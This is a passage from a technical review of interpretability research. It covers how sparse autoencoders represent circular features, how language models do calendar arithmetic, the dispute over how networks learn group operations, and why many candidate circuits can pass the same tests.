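Sixteen latents thus explain 98.7% of the variance, but none of them encodes the angle itself. Each one corresponds to an arc 22.5° wide. Within that arc, its value varies only between 0.98 and 1 and is symmetric about the midpoint.

A better dictionary has four latents that point along the positive and negative axes. It reconstructs every point exactly, and its latents' values are the cosine and sine that the circuit multiplies. But it usually needs two active latents instead of one, and their values add up to 1.27 on average instead of about 1. Limiting either the number of active latents or the sum of their values therefore favors the arcs, much as SAEs on the IOI task used many latents for a name order with two values.

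Arcs are also easy to mislabel, because the circle is hard to recognize from a list of the numbers on an arc. At frequency 14 modulo 113, neighbors on the circle differ by 8, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the modulus. One of the sixteen latents would be active on 89, 97, 105, 0, 8, 16 and 24.

Because the embedding in Nanda and colleagues' network combines five circles, another solution has an even lower loss. An SAE with 113 latents, one for each number, would reconstruct every embedding perfectly with one active latent. Its activations would identify only the number. The circles would still be present in the arrangement of the latents' directions, but an analyst would find them only by looking at all the latents together.

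No one seems to have published a comparison of SAE latents with this Fourier circuit. It would be fairly easy, since there are only 12,769 possible inputs. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tests a different way of choosing directions on modular-addition transformers. It labels each direction by computing its value on every input and finding which frequencies account for it. The same procedure would work for latents.

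*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) describes the closest experiment. Xu's transformers read 32 tokens, pick out the values that follow special markers, and add them modulo 8 or 16. Of several hundred SAE latents, three to five correlated strongly with the number of markers or their positions. Setting these to zero hardly affected accuracy, and Xu concludes that the SAE captured bookkeeping while the addition itself stayed distributed. The experiment doesn't really establish this, because the ablated latents were chosen for their link to the markers and so weren't the most likely to encode the sum. If the SAE had split the sum among latents that each covered an arc of the circle of possible values, removing a handful of them might not have done much either.

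### Circles in language models

If each SAE latent covers an arc of a circle, latents for neighboring arcs should point in similar directions, and grouping similar latents might recover the circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, using SAEs for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2 small, the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. Only three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small gave these circles, and Engels and colleagues couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

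They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. GPT-2 small got 8 and 10, so it has the circles but can't do the task. In Mistral and Llama 3 8B, they moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole vector.

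The circle in that test came from a labeled probe. The circle from the SAE group did nearly as well in layer 8 of Mistral. The intervention should push the logit difference between the original and the new answer below zero, and the SAE's circle brought it to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe's. When both circles were applied unchanged in layer 6, the SAE's still gave −2.32, but the probe's gave 0.03. The SAE's circle was therefore more stable than the supervised one, though the latents represented it only as a group.

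These interventions change which day the model starts from, but they don't show that it adds by moving around the weekday circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the calculation in a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it doesn't add this way. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token in layer 18, and a circular probe finds no reliable month circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

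The most convincing test took the part of the activation that holds the result in a month question and copied it into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the expected number, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month, and it distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Even for month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation often produced the correct sum, in this case 30, so the error came from converting the number back to a month.

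The model adds by rotating on circles for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The 28 neurons from the previous section do this addition, in separate groups for different periods, and the model uses them for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Feucht and colleagues studied a later Llama model than Engels and colleagues did, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, the later model doesn't add modulo 12 on its circle of twelve months, although that was a natural assumption for a model in which such a circle is causally important.

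### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues had also seen signs that the weekday circle is continuous. "Very early on Monday" shifted the representation a little toward Sunday, and "very late" shifted it toward Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

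The model also doesn't seem to use the shifts. When Gupta and colleagues moved the representation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along the direction in which early and late prompts differ *outside* the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. When a sentence says that a flight is usually on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the representation moves from one day's position toward the center of the circle, not along the circle toward the other day.

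Earlier work found that steering along the ring changed behavior smoothly. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to steering close to the output, where the representation turns almost directly into logits. When they steered in layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. Part of that pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names, but a weaker version remains without them.

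The arc calculation assumes that activations occur all around the circle. If they occur at only seven positions, seven latents can reconstruct them all exactly. An SAE with one latent per weekday would then describe the model correctly, but it would leave out the order of the days.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined SAEs on concepts that vary more smoothly, including years, colors and temperatures, in Llama 3.1 8B. It first tested SAEs on 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, embedded in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs came closest to giving each shape its own small set of latents when about four latents were active. With fewer active latents, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, each shape was spread over many redundant ones. In the language model, all five SAE designs resembled the redundant case. Most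 designs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that fired on a particular decade.

Bhalla and colleagues also question grouping latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues did. Latents for the same concept often had dissimilar directions. In a small test with three latents for each of three concepts, statistics on which latents fire together sorted them better than direction did. The circle explains how both papers could be right. Neighbors among eight arc latents have a cosine of 0.71, so similarity links them in a chain around the circle. The four latents along the axes describe the circle better, but they have cosines of 0 or −1 with each other, so grouping by direction would miss them.

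### Multiplication in the wrong basis

Analysts who work by hand also have to choose which directions to examine. Several found nearly every frequency in networks trained on modular *multiplication*, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they found so many frequencies because they used the Fourier transform suited to addition.

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and this also works modulo a prime. The powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6, the same as 20 modulo 7. When the numbers are ordered by their logarithms, the embedding of a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 has only a few frequencies, and its neurons sort cleanly by frequency.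 The earlier analysts correctly measured a dense spectrum but mistook it for a property of the network, when it depended on how they had ordered the numbers.

### The dispute over groups

Addition and multiplication modulo a prime both form groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The shuffles of five cards form another group, with 120 elements. Applying shuffle a after shuffle b usually gives a different result from applying b after a, so this group can't be represented as rotations of a single circle.

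The usual Fourier transform is specific to modular addition, so *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) proposes a generalization. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. According to the paper, the network computes ρ(a)ρ(b) and gives each candidate c a logit proportional to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For rotations in a plane by angles A, B and C, the trace is 2cos(A + B − C), so the Clock is a special case.

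Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied networks trained on shuffles and concluded that they use a different algorithm. They found neurons that respond to cosets. A coset is the set of elements obtained by combining one fixed element with every member of a smaller group, such as all 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. If b moves the top card to second place, and a moves the card in second place to fourth, then b followed by a moves the top card to fourth. A few such facts are enough to identify the whole combined shuffle.

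The two accounts are hard to separate because they share much of their evidence. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, whose entry in row 3 and column 1 is 1 exactly when the shuffle moves the first card to third place. These matrices form a representation, and each entry also shows whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. In a Fourier analysis of the group, a neuron that detects one coset will therefore look as if it belongs to a representation. The matrix account predicts weights that line up with representations, but finding such weights doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. Neurons that respond to cosets also don't show how the network combines them into an answer.

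*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu et al., 2024) brought the accounts closer together. It describes the neurons for a representation as projecting onto a small set of vectors that the group's matrices only rearrange among themselves. For shuffles of five cards, one such set has five vectors, one for each card position. The vectors belong to the representation, and the shuffles that send one given vector to another form a coset.

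They also tested their explanation more rigorously than correlations and ablations allow, by turning it into a proof of a minimum accuracy for a given network. The proof takes less computation than checking every pair of inputs. An explanation that leaves out something important gives a weak guarantee. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee, while the new one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks trained on five-card shuffles. For the others, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too loose to show that the explanation works.

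## When several circuits pass the same tests

The rival accounts of group multiplication came from different researchers studying similar networks. In a small enough network, one team can list every account that passes the usual tests, and there are often thousands. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for tiny networks that compute logical functions. It uses no learned dictionary, so any ambiguity comes from circuit analysis itself.

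### Every explanation of XOR

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They looked for explanations in two ways.

The first search started with circuits. It covered every combination of neurons and connections, kept those that still computed XOR with everything else deleted, and then looked for logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. It found 85 circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

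The second search starts with algorithms. The researchers wrote down a formula for XOR, looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate values, and tested each placement of those values by interchange, which copies activations between runs, as MIB does for the carry in addition. With only two formulas, they found 159 placements that passed every time.

A second XOR network, which they describe in more detail, shows how one circuit can have so many readings. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer and an output neuron. The more inputs are on, the lower the activation of its first neuron. To treat this neuron as a logic gate, an analyst has to choose a cutoff above which it counts as 1, and two cutoffs work:

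| Inputs that are on | Value with a cutoff of −0.003 | Value with a cutoff of 0.321 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | NAND (not both) | NOR (neither) |

The second neuron can also be either gate. XOR is true when NAND is true and NOR is false, so the circuit needs one of each, but the activations don't determine which neuron computes which gate. Of the circuit's 24 readings, 12 assign the gates one way and 12 the other.

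Within each dozen, the readings differ in the gates they assign to later neurons, and some of these differences are slight. For example, one later neuron fits both "NAND or NOR" and plain "NAND". The two gates disagree only when NOR is true and NAND is false, which never happens in normal operation.

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. The number fell as one network was trained on more functions at once, but only up to about four. Untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance also had multiple explanations. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

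Interventions rule out many of these explanations. Suppose we run the second network with both inputs off, but replace the first neuron's activation with its value from a run with both inputs on. This changes the activation from 1 to 0 whether the neuron computes NAND or NOR. The output should stay at 0 if the neuron computes NAND, but change to 1 if it computes NOR.

Méloux and colleagues ran interchange tests like this on the second network, and only 12 placements passed. All 12 put "both inputs are on", or its negation, in the second neuron. This contradicts half of the circuit's 24 readings. The 12 placements use four formulas, all equivalent to "at least one input is on, and not both", though two of them state part of this twice. So most of the apparent disagreement disappears for this network. In wider networks, which have more spare neurons, thousands of placements can pass even the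 interchange test.

### Transformers with few weights

One response to this ambiguity is to train networks in which fewer circuits could pass the same tests. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers to predict Python code. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so an analyst has few connections to follow.

To find a circuit, the researchers trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still did the task well. A node is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

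The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts.

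Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list also caused the model to close the list with two brackets. These results are strong evidence for the explanation because the researchers derived the mistakes from the circuit before testing for them.

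Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Causal scrubbing replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from another, randomly chosen input, instead of with the average. It also requires that any two activations with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable.

### What pruning can find

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship program later repeated the experiment on models trained on short stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, and the researcher then checked whether they matched what the full model does.

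The first check used a task the model had no reason to learn. After a phrase like "when Leo ran," the model normally continues with "he" or "she". The researcher asked the pruning method for a circuit that continues with "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so size is somewhat informative, but a small, accurate circuit isn't proof that the model contains that mechanism. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and training the mask is an efficient way to search them.

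Comparing activations before and after pruning revealed other problems. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, and the circuit works only because its remaining nodes are nearly inactive on everything except names. Another node separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

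The most informative check used new inputs. In a simplified version of the IOI task, prompts name two people and the model must choose the pronoun for the first. The researcher pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by finding the first person's gender, or by a shortcut, choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people have the same gender, the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't be relying on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits got almost all the same-gender prompts wrong.

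Part of the problem may be the model's normalization step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. After pruning, little is left in the stream, so the step magnifies whatever the remaining nodes write. Fixing the scale at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalize better to same-gender prompts in the bigger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

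These results are weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because the replication replaced deleted nodes with zero instead of their average. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The replication also counts only against this way of extracting circuits, not against training with sparse weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids pruning by examining weights one at a time, and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

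One commenter on the replication proposed pruning by deleting random subsets of the nodes outside a circuit, or subsets chosen to do the most damage. Deleting all the outside nodes at once lets the search pick deletions whose side effects happen to cancel. Deleting subsets would make this much harder.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Interchange tests have a similar weakness when researchers use training to find where a variable is stored. DAS, the supervised method in MIB, chooses what to swap by rotating the activation space. A rotation is a fairly simple map, but the definition of a successful match also allows complex ones.

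Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative unless the map is restricted in some way. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, there is a map under which every swap changes the network's answer exactly as the algorithm requires. The assumptions include that each layer's activations still distinguish all inputs and that every possible answer can be reached from some activation at each layer. A flexible map can then carry out the algorithm itself by identifying which input produced an activation, computing the algorithm's variables from that input, and, after a swap, producing an activation that leads to the required answer.

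Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on IOI, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. For a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance.

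That makes linear maps look like the sensible choice, and Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Restricting the map to linear directions assumes that the network stores its variables along such directions, and SAEs rely on a similar assumption. If DAS and an SAE find the same direction, that is some evidence that the direction matters, but not independent evidence that the network represents the variable linearly, because both methods could misdescribe a variable stored in another form. The assumptions differ, though, because DAS uses a rotation, whose coordinates are at right angles and no more numerous than the dimensions of the space. Unlike an SAE, it therefore has no direct way to represent a whole set of features in superposition.

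Testing on new inputs helps here too. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy dropped sharply. A map that had located the model's own variable for name order should have worked for the new names too. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will generalize.

### Large weights with no useful role

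Analysts could avoid both masks and maps by reading connections directly from the weights, for example by computing the product Dᵢ · Eⱼ for two transcoder latents. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a note from Anthropic, shows how this can mislead.

The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents for its MLP layer and calculated the direct connections between all tokens, positions, latents and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights. Because these weights all derive from 2.9 million parameters, they can't all vary independently, and some will be large by accident.

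The note's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The transcoder can't be the cause, since this path runs straight from the input token to the output.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN", because other paths almost always outweigh it. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves "E" up to second.

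Another latent is active on line breaks in repetitive code. It depends mainly on attention, which detects the code, and on negative weights, which keep it off on other kinds of whitespace. Its largest positive weights make it look like a detector of a token's position in the text. This is misleading because position also reaches the latent through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant value. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected.

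Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3, but the remaining 30% are still far too many to read. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the weights, or some 8 million, nearly three times the model's parameter count. They suspect that a better set of latents would help more than a better filter. Attribution graphs partly avoid the problem because they include only latents active on a given prompt. However, interference weights are still part of the network, and predicting its behavior on unusual text may require the harmful ones.

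### When rivals conflict

Having several valid explanations is not necessarily a problem. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works for that purpose.

Some circuits in language models seem to be alternatives of this harmless kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures that compute the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, and attributes this to superposition. For example, suppose five components add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the right answer's lead, and a circuit passes if its components add at least 6 in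 total. The components worth 5 and 1 form a passing circuit, and so do those worth 4 and 2, though the two circuits share no components. Ablating one component at a time would show that all five contribute.

But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices that analysts make, found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

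Comparing outputs is a poor way to choose between circuits that pass the same tests. In another experiment on tiny XOR networks, two circuits were still hard to tell apart when given noisy inputs or inputs far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1. In a network trained without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on extreme inputs, so the tests didn't consistently favor one circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, because several can be equally small.

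*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why different problems need different remedies. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish.) If a method is so flexible that many explanations fit the same data, as with nonlinear maps, restricting the explanations helps. If the network itself contains several sufficient mechanisms, researchers need more targeted interventions, such as interchange tests on single components. They should also run the same method on networks with randomized weights, to see how good an explanation it produces when there is nothing to explain. With 20 such networks, a result better than all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. This control can expose a method that finds circuits even in randomized networks, but it can't distinguish between two circuits in the trained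 network. If no available intervention can distinguish them either, the paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations.
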